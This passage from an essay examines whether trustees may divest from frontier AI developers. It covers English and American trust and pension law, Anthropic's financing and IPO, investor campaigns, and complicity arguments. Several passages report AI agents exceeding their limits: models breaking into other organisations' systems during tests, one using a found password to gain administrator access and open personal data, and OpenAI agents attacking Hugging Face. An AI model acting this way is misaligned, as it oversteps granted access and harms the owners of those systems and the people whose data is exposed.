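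In *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor*, the judge, Green (2022), approved the policy. He held that a direct conflict with a charity's purposes does not automatically rule out an investment. This was partly because trustees often can't tell which companies conflict with those purposes, and an honest failure to spot one should not be a breach of trust. He also rejected the complaint that the trustees should have considered engagement instead, since they had reasonably concluded that a dramatic shift in investment was necessary.

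A charity trustee in England now has to work through roughly these steps:

1. If the charity's governing document forbids an investment, she can't make it.
2. Otherwise, she considers whether she can reasonably believe that the investment might conflict with the charity's purposes.
3. If so, she weighs how likely and how serious the conflict is against how likely and how serious the financial effect of exclusion would be. She can count lost donations and damage to the charity's reputation.
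4. She adopts a reasonable and proportionate policy. If she has weighed these things properly, a court won't overrule her merely because it would have decided differently.

Green warned trustees to be careful about decisions made purely on moral grounds, because a charity's supporters may legitimately disagree. Allen thinks Green should have ruled such decisions out. He argues that trustees who ignore returns altogether are not investing, and so are misusing a power they have only for that purpose. He would require their dominant aim to be a suitable return for the risk, and would let ethics guide their choice among the many portfolios that meet it. This seems sensible, and the two charities would have passed his test, because they kept a demanding target for returns.

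Strictly, the judgment protects only those two charities, but other judges are likely to follow it. In *Responsible investment by charities*, Maloney and James apply the judgment's principles to universities, almost 100 of which had committed to divesting from fossil fuels in the preceding eight years.

### Baltimore's pensions

In 1986 Baltimore's city council ordered three pension funds for city employees, worth $1.2 billion, to sell their shares in companies doing business in South Africa. The funds' trustees sued, arguing that the order made them break their duties of prudence and loyalty.

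The order covered 120 of the companies in the S&P 500 and about 40% of the index's value. The trial judge found that selling would cost $750,000 at first, or one sixteenth of 1% of the funds, and then $1.2 million a year, or a tenth of 1%. Most of the yearly cost came from lower interest on short-term cash. No witness would say that the return on the funds' shares would fall.

Maryland's highest court upheld the order in *Board of Trustees of the Employees' Retirement System v. Mayor of Baltimore*. Eldridge (1989) wrote that it would be unwise to stop trustees from considering social consequences whenever doing so cost "even a penny more". If the cost was *de minimis*, too small to matter, a trustee broke neither duty. The order was easier to uphold because the trustees could find suitable replacements in every sector of the economy and could suspend the sales if they became imprudent.

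Eldridge noted that a growing number of members objected to the old investments. He did not rely on a member vote, however, and held that members have no right to direct how the funds invest.

The judgment gives divesting trustees a useful argument, but it sets no threshold for how large a cost must be to matter. The trustees in the case were also obeying elected politicians, so their decision is easier to defend than one made by trustees acting on their own convictions.

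### Endowments and New York's fossil fuel shares

Nearly every American state has adopted a version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a 2006 model law for the endowments of universities and other charities. It requires these charities to invest prudently, to diversify unless special circumstances justify not doing so, and to consider their charitable purposes. They must also consider whether an asset has a special relationship to those purposes, or special value for them.

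UPMIFA does not mention ethical exclusion. A medical school could reasonably cite its own purposes as grounds for avoiding tobacco shares, but a university that wants to avoid oil shares would have to explain how they conflict with teaching and research. Courts have had few chances to settle such questions, partly because state attorneys general normally enforce charities' duties. In 2016 a Massachusetts appeals court held that a group of Harvard students could not sue to make the university sell its fossil fuel shares.

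Opponents of divestment have had similar trouble getting courts to hear their claims. In 2023 several New York City employees sued three of the city's pension funds for selling fossil fuel shares, arguing that the funds had put climate goals ahead of their members. A state judge dismissed the suit in 2024 because the employees would receive the same fixed pensions whether or not the sale was a mistake. The decision therefore doesn't show that selling the shares was prudent or loyal. In Baltimore, part of pensioners' benefits depended on the funds' returns, so the court had to consider what the sales would cost them.

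### American Airlines and the federal rules

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal law, governs most private employers' pension plans in the United States. It requires trustees to act solely in the interest of the plan's members and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying reasonable expenses. The Department of Labor's *Financial Factors in Selecting Plan Investments* (2020) notes that courts have said trustees must make decisions "with an eye single" to members' interests. Baltimore had copied ERISA's wording into its own code, so the Maryland court showed that a judge could accept this language and still allow a small cost. However, its ruling doesn't bind federal courts.

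In 2023 Bryan Spence, an American Airlines pilot, sued the company over its retirement plan. He objected to investment managers who "pursue political agendas" through environmental, social and governance (ESG) strategies and votes at shareholder meetings, according to Insurance Journal's *American Airlines Must Face Lawsuit Over ESG Retirement Investing* (2024).

In January 2025 Judge Reed O'Connor found that the airline had been disloyal, because it let its own ESG interests and those of BlackRock, the plan's investment manager, influence the plan. He did not find it imprudent, because it had followed normal industry practice. In September he awarded no damages, because Spence had not proved that the plan lost money, according to the final judgment in *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025). But he ordered the airline to keep ESG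 aims out of the plan, appoint independent members to its benefits committee and stop voting for non-financial reasons, according to Ballotpedia's *Judge restricts ESG use in American Airlines 401(k) plan*. In February 2026 Spence's lawyers won $4.6 million in fees, as Law360's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc., et al* records.

Buckmann reports in *Viewing ESG and ERISA Through a Political Lens* that many pension lawyers found the result puzzling, since many courts don't consider disloyalty until they have found imprudence. But loyalty and prudence are different duties, and a fiduciary can have the wrong motives even if the fund has lost nothing. The better criticism is that the ruling may apply to almost every fiduciary. A lawyer at Ropes & Gray, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits*, said that working with a manager who has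 made statements in favour of ESG is "not a rare fact pattern".

The ruling also poses a risk for investors who prefer engagement to divestment, because much of Spence's complaint was about voting. A private pension plan that keeps its AI shares and votes them for safety reasons could face the same accusation as one that sells them. According to Willkie's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026), this was the only court to have ruled on how ERISA's duties apply to ESG investing as of February 2026, so other judges may well rule differently.

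The Department of Labor's current rule dates from 2022. It states that climate change and other ESG factors may be relevant to risk and return. It also allows two kinds of non-financial reason:

- **Ties.** If two investments serve the plan's financial interests equally well, trustees may choose between them on other grounds.
- **Members' preferences.** Where members choose their own investments from a menu, trustees may consider what members want when they decide which prudent funds to offer.

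Twenty-six states challenged the 2022 rule, and a federal judge in Texas upheld it in 2023. The following year an appeals court told him to reconsider, because the Supreme Court had just ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws (Ogletree Deakins, *DOL Plans To Replace ESG Rule For Retirement Plan Fiduciaries*, 2025). He upheld it again in February 2025, and the states' case returned to the appeals court. In May the department told that court it would replace the rule.

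The department published its proposal on 23 November 2026. Trustees would have to act "with the exclusive purpose of maximizing" members' financial benefits and could no longer rely on either non-financial reason, according to the National Law Review's *DOL Proposes Changes to ERISA Investment Rules*. Even the stricter 2020 rule kept a version of the tie-breaker provision, as K&L Gates' *DOL Takes Another Swing At ESG* (2026) points out. The new standard would also cover voting and talks with companies. Trustees could still consider an ethical issue if it affected risk or return.

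The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the 2022 rule remains in force until the department adopts a final one. Willkie reports that the House of Representatives has also approved a bill to curb ESG investing by private pension plans. A law would be harder than a rule for a later administration to reverse. It would also be harder to challenge, because courts reviewing a rule no longer have to defer to the department's reading of ERISA.

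### Three routes to excluding an AI company

Under these laws, a trustee has three possible grounds for excluding a frontier AI company: its shares are a bad investment, they conflict with her institution's purpose, or the people she invests for object to them. The table shows roughly where each ground is available. It omits American state and city pension funds because their rules vary and some states restrict divestment by law.

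| | Financial risk | Conflict with purpose | Beneficiaries' shared views |
|---|---|---|---|
| English charity | Yes | Yes, after weighing the cost | Only as part of weighing support and reputation |
| English pension scheme | Yes | No, its purpose is to pay pensions | Yes, if the cost is small enough |
| American university | Yes | Probably | Only as part of weighing support and reputation |
| Private American pension plan | Yes | No, its purpose is to pay pensions | Only in choosing which prudent funds to offer, until the rule changes |

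**Financial risk.** Every trustee can refuse to buy shares that she thinks are overpriced or too risky. She might expect an AI company to lose lawsuits, or a regulator to halt its most profitable product after an accident. She should be able to show that she studied the price and took advice. If her notes mostly discuss human extinction and mention the valuation only at the end, a court may suspect that the financial reason was a pretext.

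The gravest risk from AI gives a pension trustee little financial reason to sell. A catastrophe that killed everyone would wipe out the pensioners and the rest of the portfolio too, so selling one company's shares would protect nobody's pension. The risk of an accident that ruined one company but left the economy standing is a much better financial reason to sell, though a less serious moral one.

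**Conflict with purpose.** The *Butler-Sloss* test suits prospective harm quite well, because it covers potential conflicts and requires trustees to consider how likely and how serious they are. A charity that funds research on preventing AI disasters has an obvious case for excluding companies it thinks may cause one. It needs a reasonable view, not proof, so disagreement among experts does not by itself defeat the case. But an AI charity will have to do more to explain its standard than the climate charities did, because they could cite the Paris Agreement, which nearly every government had signed, and AI has no equivalent.

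A university has a weaker case. An AI company may help its scientists but also help its students cheat, so it is hard to say whether the company advances or obstructs education. The university could argue, correctly, that human extinction would end education, but this would give every charity the same reason to exclude the company, whatever the charity's purpose. Allen would not object, since he sees no reason why a charity for people in financial hardship should care less about investing responsibly than an environmental one. Under the judgment as it stands, though, a university would do better to identify a more specific conflict or show that it is losing donors.

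The cost also matters, and the Maryland court accepted one of 0.1 percentage points a year. On the earlier estimates, the extra risk from excluding one large AI company is as bad for an index fund as losing 0.02 percentage points of return a year, and excluding all fifteen is as bad as losing 0.46. Those fifteen companies make up about the same share of the index as Baltimore's excluded companies did, but they are concentrated in technology, where a trustee would struggle to find replacements. The comparison is rough because the court counted fees and lost interest, not extra risk.

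**Beneficiaries' shared views.** Trustees of an English pension scheme may act on non-financial grounds if they pass a two-part test from the Law Commission, which reviews English law. They need good reason to think that members share their concern, and there must be no risk of significant financial detriment. When the Supreme Court approved the test in 2020, one judge instead wrote "significant risk of financial detriment". Allen suggests that he may have changed the wording by accident, but the difference could decide an AI case. A fund that excludes a company that makes up 1% of its portfolio has roughly an even chance of earning slightly less than it otherwise would. Such a small loss would hardly be significant detriment under the Law Commission's wording, but it is likely enough to be a significant risk under the judge's.

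Members' disagreement about AI is the bigger difficulty. Suppose 40% of a scheme's members want to exclude a developer, 15% want to keep it and 45% have no opinion. The trustees could fairly say that most members with a view support them, but not that members in general share their concern. If 50% wanted to exclude it and 45% wanted to keep it, the trustees would be taking sides. A survey would help only if it named the companies and the likely cost. As the South African polls showed, people who support a cause may stop supporting it when asked what they would give up.

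Even strong agreement among members doesn't oblige trustees to act. In 2021 two members of the main pension scheme for British academics tried to sue its directors, partly for keeping fossil fuel investments. One of them, McGaughey, alleged in *Witness Statement of the First Claimant* that the directors had preferred their own ethical views to those of "the large majority of Scheme members". The courts refused to let the claim go ahead.

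Where members have individual accounts, trustees can offer a fund that excludes frontier AI companies instead of deciding for everyone. Members who choose it bear the cost, and the others can keep their shares. This doesn't work for a scheme that promises a fixed pension from a single pool. The employer may have to cover any losses there, so members can vote for an exclusion at someone else's expense. In the United States, the provision on members' preferences supports offering such a fund if it is also a prudent investment. If the department's proposal becomes final, trustees will have to justify the fund on financial grounds alone.

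## How frontier AI is financed, and whether leverage or stigma could reach it

Because frontier AI developers spend so much, they look more vulnerable than tobacco companies were to investors withholding capital. But several groups fund that spending, and some have commercial reasons to continue regardless of what universities and pension funds decide.

### Who pays

Google and Meta can cover much of their AI spending from advertising. xAI merged with Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, so it can draw on whatever SpaceX earns or raises (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them and started with private investors, on whom OpenAI still relies heavily. OpenAI reported a $122 billion funding round in March and secured another $11 billion in November, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters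 exercise extra share option* (2026).

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to follow because it had to publish a prospectus in October before selling shares to the public. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding in 2021, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Some of this came from venture capital firms and sovereign wealth funds. At least one large investor, GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, gives safety as a reason to buy. It praised the company's "thoughtful approach to AI development" and said it was setting a new standard for safety.

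Suppliers provided much of the rest. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both have conditionally promised more. Anthropic has in turn committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Critics call such deals circular. If Google invests $10 billion and Anthropic spends it on Google's chips, Google has in effect swapped computing power for shares. Unlike a university, a supplier can therefore finance a developer partly to win a customer.

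Lenders mostly finance Anthropic indirectly. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom promises to cover the debt if necessary. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October. Anthropic also has a $15 billion credit line from a group of banks, and can borrow up to $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares.

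Customers now bring in large sums too. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic raises $81B in record IPO, eclipsing SpaceX debut*. (Its net loss for the first half was a startling $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly because convertible notes and similar instruments had become more valuable as the company did.)

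### The listing of 19 November 2026

Anthropic first planned to sell 801.4 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, alongside 23.6 million that belonged to its seven founders. Strong demand let it raise its own part to 956.4 million shares and the price to $83, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. Anthropic (2026) announced the day after trading began that the banks managing the sale had exercised an option to buy another 147 million shares from the company. Seven technology companies also bought $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Those shares carry no votes, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic eleva a 93.500 millones de dólares su salida a bolsa* (2026).

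| Purchase | Shares | Amount before fees | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the public offering | 1,103 million | $91.6 billion | Anthropic |
| Founders' shares in the public offering | 24 million | $2.0 billion | The founders |
| Private placement | 313 million | $26 billion | Anthropic |
| Shares traded on the Nasdaq from 19 November | Varies | Market price | Whoever sold them |

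The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. An investor who bought at the opening price paid $28.50 more than Anthropic had received for the same share, and the full $111.50 went to another investor.

Most index funds are in this position, because they buy once a company joins the index they follow. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Intropic estimated such funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. That is about 340 million shares, worth $28 billion at the offer price. Little or none of this money goes to Anthropic. But investors in the offering knew that index funds would soon have to buy, and may have paid more for that reason. A pension fund that switches to an index without AI developers before a listing could therefore slightly reduce the amount the company raises.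 Switching after the listing has no such effect until the company next sells shares.

### If a tenth of the buyers had refused

Investors placed orders for nearly $500 billion of stock in Anthropic's IPO. If the investors behind a tenth of that money had refused on ethical grounds, orders for about $450 billion would have remained. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, cautions that these orders were non-binding and padded. Investors who expect to receive only a fraction of what they ask for tend to ask for more. Still, Anthropic and its founders sold $93.5 billion of shares, so they could have lost a tenth of the genuine demand and sold everything as long as that demand was at least $104 billion, or about a fifth of the orders.

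The refusal might still have lowered the price, since bankers set it by judging demand. In the last of the table's three possible outcomes, the banks still buy an extra 15% of the smaller offering.

| Effect of the refusal | Anthropic receives | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None, because others take the shares at $83 | $91.6 billion | None |
| The price falls to $78, the top of the original range | $86.1 billion | $5.5 billion |
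| The price falls to $78 and Anthropic doesn't enlarge the offer | $72.2 billion | $19.4 billion |

The first outcome seems the most likely. Anthropic could have raised almost $16 billion more from the same shares at the first day's closing price, which suggests that it left plenty of demand unused. Some of that demand was short-lived, since the price fell by more than 10% early the next day, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic*. But the company already held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and even $19.4 billion is only a little more than its revenue in one quarter. It is also unclear whether campaigners could ever persuade a tenth of buyers, which is over five times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate of socially responsible investors' share of American capital.

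### What investors have done

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, oversees pension funds with about $330 billion. In October 2026 he wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to delay the company's IPO until it had dealt with concerns about safety and governance. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and according to Daily Sabah, Levine wrote that the same prudence should apply to "the timing of an IPO". He also argued that a catastrophic accident after the listing would be disastrous for the share price.

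The city's funds had only $7 million in Anthropic, through private equity, according to CNA. That is about 0.002% of their assets, so Levine had almost nothing to withdraw. The funds' stake was also about to grow, because they track the Russell 3000 index and would buy the shares automatically once Anthropic joined it. The company opened talks with Levine, according to Teleborsa's *Anthropic dialoga con Comptroller di New York dopo la lettera* (2026), but it filed its prospectus publicly eleven days after news of the letter broke and listed in November as planned. Levine doesn't appear to have announced any concession.

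SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, appealed to the banks instead. On 21 October it asked Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley to postpone the listing, and in November it urged pension funds to be cautious about buying, according to its *Artificial Intelligence*. The appeal to the banks resembles the early campaign against bank loans to South Africa, and it was sensible to approach the few firms the sale depended on. But 22 banks were sharing a fee of about $550 million, and if one had dropped out, the others would have earned more.

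Shareholders of large technology companies have mostly asked for information. Makinde and Lee, in *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, count about 55 proposals on AI in the United States and Canada in 2024 and 2025. One asked Meta to report each year on misinformation from its generative AI, and won 53.6% of the votes that insiders did not control. It failed because Meta's founder holds shares with extra votes. At Netflix and Apple, proposals for a report on how the companies use AI won 43.3% and 37.5%. The union federation that filed similar proposals at Disney and Comcast withdrew them after reaching agreements with the companies. This is a respectable record for engagement, but a company could publish all these reports without delaying the training of its next model.

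Voting is likely to achieve even less at Anthropic. Its founders together control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on important matters, including the election of some directors, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

Many pension savers own part of these companies without knowing it. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* counts 182 pension funds that have invested in at least one of 32 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose generative AI has current or possible military uses. Pension funds generally hold such stakes through private funds whose managers pick the investments, so the count measures their exposure to these companies more than their approval of them.

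The same briefing mentions that Norwegian and Swiss pension funds have dropped Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to armed forces. This comes close to divestment from frontier AI, but Palantir doesn't develop frontier models, and the funds objected to its military work. No investor seems to have publicly excluded OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI on ethical grounds, let alone because their systems might cause a catastrophe, though a small charity could have done so without attracting attention.

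One reason may be that many fund managers consider the largest technology companies too important to sell. They cite guidance from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which accepts that a diversified portfolio may need certain categories of company. Pachoud and Grova, in *Index investors can't shirk responsibility on big tech, AI and human rights*, reply that under the United Nations principles on business and human rights, an investor who can't easily sell must press the company harder. They add that somebody chose to follow the index, which is true, though that choice is expensive to reverse.

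### Could refusing capital work?

The case for leverage rests more on Anthropic's computing bills than on its stock market listing. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally that puts the company's computing commitments at up to $807 billion over the coming decade. Another estimate is nearly $900 billion. Some of these agreements are conditional. Spread evenly over ten years, $900 billion is $90 billion a year. In October the company was earning revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year, which also has to cover staff pay. The plan therefore depends on rapid growth. Amodei said early in 2026 that if growth came a year later than a company expected, "then you go bankrupt".

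Anthropic's revenue growth is already slowing, from about 140% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. If revenue fell far short of expectations, Anthropic would have to raise money when investors were nervous, and the chip-leasing companies might struggle to renew their loans. South Africa was in a similar position in 1985, when a few banks' refusal to renew loans was enough to start a crisis. Campaigners who want banks to refuse AI developers at such a moment would have to persuade them years earlier, as campaigners did with coal. The banks' policies would also have to cover leasing companies, since a ban on lending to developers would not apply to loans taken out by the companies that lease them chips.

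OpenAI may be easier to reach. Its losses grew in the second quarter, and it still raises money in private rounds, where investors watch one another closely. If a respected fund declines to invest and explains why, others may wonder what it knows and hold back too.

The case against leverage is stronger, at least for now. Anthropic had about $237 billion after the listing, even before the banks bought their extra shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO*. That would cover payments of $90 billion a year for more than two and a half years, even with no revenue. The companies in the private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all sell chips or computing power or make parts of them. They have good reason to step in if other investors refuse. Lenders to the chip-leasing companies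 can turn to Broadcom for repayment, so they don't need to be confident in Anthropic.

Investors also expect AI to be enormously profitable, so a slightly higher cost of capital would stop few projects. OpenAI postponed its listing after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but private investors still valued it at $1.25 trillion in November, up from $852 billion in March. If a serious and well-publicised accident doesn't drive investors away, a university's ethical objection probably won't. A collapse in expected profits might, but then lenders would leave to protect their money, and campaigners would have added little.

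### Less careful investors

If New York's pension funds refused to buy Anthropic's shares and a hedge fund with no interest in safety bought them instead, one small shareholder would replace another and little would change, because the founders can outvote everyone else on most matters. Defenders of investment often treat such a replacement as a serious loss, which it would be if shareholders ran the company. The founders' control also weakens the case for staying invested in order to vote.

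The replacement of one company by another is a bigger problem. Investors who care about safety are more likely to own developers that advertise their caution, so their refusal to invest would mainly affect those developers. It would hardly affect Google and Meta, which have advertising revenue, or xAI, which got an F in the *AI Safety Index* and whose parent raised $75 billion in June. Investors should still apply the same rule to every developer, even though the effects would be unequal.

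A refusal might also change how a company behaves with the money it has left. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Amodei said at the opening of trading that the listing put Anthropic in a stronger position, and that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. Having more money may well help, since a company that is running out of cash can't easily wait three months for a safety test, and Anthropic did delay training a powerful model over security concerns when it had plenty of money. But a chief executive's remarks on the day of a record share sale are poor evidence of what he will do when the payments to Amazon and Google come due. More capital also buys more chips, which developers use to build more dangerous systems.

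### Could stigma work?

A frontier developer depends on a small number of researchers, nearly all of whom could find well-paid work elsewhere, whereas a cigarette company can replace most of its employees easily. If working on frontier AI became socially embarrassing, some researchers would leave and others would never apply. The listing made thousands of Anthropic's employees rich on paper, so once they can sell their shares, many will be able to afford to leave on moral grounds.

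Resignations over military work show that some staff already respond to moral concerns. The Business and Human Rights Centre mentions the resignations of an AI safety researcher at Anthropic and the head of robotics at OpenAI. But those who resign on principle are often the people a worried outsider would most want to stay. A stigma that drove them out could leave the work to colleagues who care less about the danger. Losing principled staff is worse than losing principled shareholders, because a researcher, unlike a small shareholder, can refuse to skip a test.

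Customers respond too, though not always in a way that restrains the industry. After OpenAI agreed to work with the military, American users uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous rate. This hurt OpenAI, but competitors gained some of those users. For a stigma to slow frontier AI as a whole, people would have to disapprove of building it at all, not just of one company's contract.

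The industry's need for public permission is more promising. Developers need land and electricity to build data centres, and local officials can often refuse them. Data centres became a heated issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, and technology shares fell afterwards because investors expected the new Congress to crack down. Ansar and colleagues expect stigma to have this effect, but voters produced it without divestment. A university that sold its AI shares next year would be joining opposition that is already widespread, and would struggle to show that its sale had made a difference.

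Governments are divided. Prosecutors from eight states sued OpenAI in October for allegedly hiding risks, and California sued it in November over the attack on Hugging Face. But the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February because the company would not let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A developer can therefore lose the government's favour for being too cautious, a risk cigarette makers did not face. A government that sees AI as a source of military and economic power has strong reasons to protect developers from critics, much as Texas protected oil companies.

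Wider ownership may give AI companies more protection. About a fifth of Anthropic's offering was set aside for individual investors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO*. Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* reports that some of the biggest public pension plans stand to gain from the company's rise. A law that halted Anthropic's most profitable work would now cost teachers' and firefighters' pension funds money. Their trustees could still support the law, but they would have to explain the loss to members.

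Anthropic's candour also makes it an odd target. Tobacco companies damaged their reputations by hiding evidence of harm, whereas Anthropic warned in its prospectus that people could lose control of AI. Campaigners can quote this warning against the company, and perhaps no other industry's leaders have given critics so much help. But investors had access to the same warning and still ordered several times more shares than the company was selling.

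Levine's letter may be a better model for campaigners than selling shares. It cost his pension funds nothing, made news around the world, and forced Anthropic to answer a public official who was about to become one of its shareholders. It didn't delay the listing. But Levine, who oversees $330 billion, asked for something specific that the company could have done, and Anthropic would have found the request harder to ignore if several of his counterparts had joined him before the banks started taking orders.

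## Whether the complicity arguments hold when AI's harm is prospective and contested

An investor who doubts that she can change frontier AI may still want no part in it. Some of the harms that critics attribute to AI have already happened, through military targeting, surveillance and hacking by AI agents. The most serious is a possible catastrophe that could kill billions of people but may never happen.

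### Harms that have already happened

The Norwegian fund's conduct criteria can deal with existing harms without new theory. They require a serious violation, a contribution by the company and a risk that the contribution will continue.

Military use fits these criteria best. The Business and Human Rights Centre cites reports that the US military relied on Anthropic's Claude in its operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Microsoft and OpenAI assisted Israeli targeting in Gaza. An investigator would have to establish that a particular operation broke the law, and then how much the AI contributed to it. A model that chose targets would contribute far more than one that summarised documents, and outsiders rarely know which it did. The criteria also require that the contribution continue, so a company can weaken the case against it by withdrawing its services. After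 reports of mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud services that an Israeli military unit was using.

The break-ins are easier to establish. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that one model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

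Under *The Ethical Investor*'s definition, these break-ins are social injuries, but probably not grave ones. A university would have good reason to vote for safer testing and much less reason to sell its shares. The break-ins matter more as evidence of what future models might do, and the Graver committee treated past misconduct the same way.

Investors also need to check which company caused the harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, describes a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. His examples of people who have already suffered include someone in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm and a Kenyan whose job labelling toxic content was traumatic. The Dutch algorithm is no reason to sell shares in a frontier developer that had nothing to do with it. But the Kenyan's work helped OpenAI build ChatGPT,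 so if his treatment was unjust, OpenAI's investors may have gained from a wrong with an identifiable victim.

### Is a risk an injury?

*The Ethical Investor* defines social injury by the impact that a company's activities "are found to have". A catastrophe that hasn't happened has had no impact, so a strict reader could conclude that it isn't a social injury.

But people can wrong others without injuring them. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. Nothing happens, and the stranger never finds out. The man has still done him a serious wrong. Driving also puts strangers at risk, yet most people think it is acceptable. The risk from each trip is tiny, drivers carry insurance, and most of those at risk benefit from roads.

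Frontier AI looks more like the revolver if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is right about the odds. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that he puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The revolver's odds of one in six, or about 17%, are in the middle of that range. Developers may also be unable to insure against such a disaster, since Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

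If the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, however, building AI is more like driving. Imposing a risk can therefore wrong people, but experts disagree about whether this risk is large enough to do so. *The Ethical Investor*'s procedure relies on opinion within the university, so many universities would probably make no finding on AI catastrophe, even if they could agree about the break-ins.

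### Who could call for divestment?

Almost everyone alive would be a victim of an AI catastrophe. Many of these people can vote, unlike the black South Africans for whom Luthuli spoke, so their governments could object on their behalf. But the leading developers are mostly in the United States and China, where citizens of other countries, such as Kenya, can't vote.

Public hostility to AI doesn't amount to a call for divestment. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that the company would list public antipathy to its product and to data centres as a key risk. But people may oppose a data centre because they worry about their electricity bills, or want a tax on AI companies because they fear for their jobs, without asking universities to sell shares.

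Many people also want the technology. A woman with an incurable cancer might accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure. She can accept that risk for herself but not for her neighbour's children. If her neighbour could veto the technology, he would be deciding for her too. A shared risk calls for a collective decision, by legislation or treaty, and no group of victims can make that decision for everyone else.

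That potential victims have not called for divestment matters less than it would have in South Africa, because investors' own lives are at risk too. Investors still need evidence about whether AI will escape human control, but potential victims have no special knowledge of this. The people who know the systems best mostly work for the developers, and many own shares in them. Because of this financial interest, their warnings deserve more weight than their reassurances, although a warning can also make a product sound powerful.

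### Taint before an accident

An AI developer could do wrong before anyone gets hurt, just as a carmaker does when it knowingly sells faulty brakes. But the developer may have a better excuse. Suppose an aircraft maker flies a new plane over a city although its engineers think the plane has a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

The company might reply that its rivals will fly worse planes over the same city whatever it does, and that its test flights teach everyone how to build safer ones. If both claims are true, the flight may be justified. Anthropic makes a similar case for itself. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic describes its approach as different from a typical company's and suggests that it is well placed to deal with the dangers. The taint argument therefore depends on how large the risk is and whether a developer's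 work increases or reduces it.

Investors should not judge a developer more harshly because its chief executive admits to being worried. If Amodei's estimate of the danger is reasonable, a rival who builds equally powerful systems and dismisses the danger is taking the same risk with less care. Judging companies by what their executives admit would also reward those that keep quiet.

### Profit before any victim exists

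The benefit argument has more trouble with timing. An investor who bought Anthropic's shares in the offering and sold them when trading opened made $28.50 a share. She has no victims to repay if no catastrophe ever comes, and if one kills everybody, she will be dead too and unable to repay them.

Kemp and colleagues avoid this problem by objecting to profit from *endangering* people, whether or not anyone is harmed. That seems right in ordinary cases. Suppose a haulage company saves $1 million by leaving its lorries' brakes unrepaired, and by luck nobody crashes. Its owners are still $1 million richer because other road users bore a risk they never agreed to.

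One way to measure such a gain is by what fair insurance would have cost. Suppose a developer's models have a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $10 trillion. Fair insurance would cost $100 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion in October. The probability and the damage are invented, but they show how insuring against a fairly small chance of a huge accident could cost more than a developer's entire revenue.

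This version of the benefit argument can apply to AI now, if the danger is real. But as with tobacco shares, an investor who sells at a profit keeps the gain, and she would do better to spend it on protecting the people she helped to endanger.

### What makes the risk unacceptable?

The Norwegian fund's test covers future conduct but sets no figure for an unacceptable risk, and Kemp and colleagues advise against setting one. They suggest that investors consider any plausible catastrophe, meaning one consistent with existing scientific knowledge. They point out that one analysis put the odds of an accidental nuclear war at only 0.9%, yet few people would call that risk fanciful.

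Plausibility is a good test for ruling out fantasies, but too many harms pass it. For example, a laboratory accident could plausibly start a pandemic, but some of the research that carries this risk also helps to produce vaccines.

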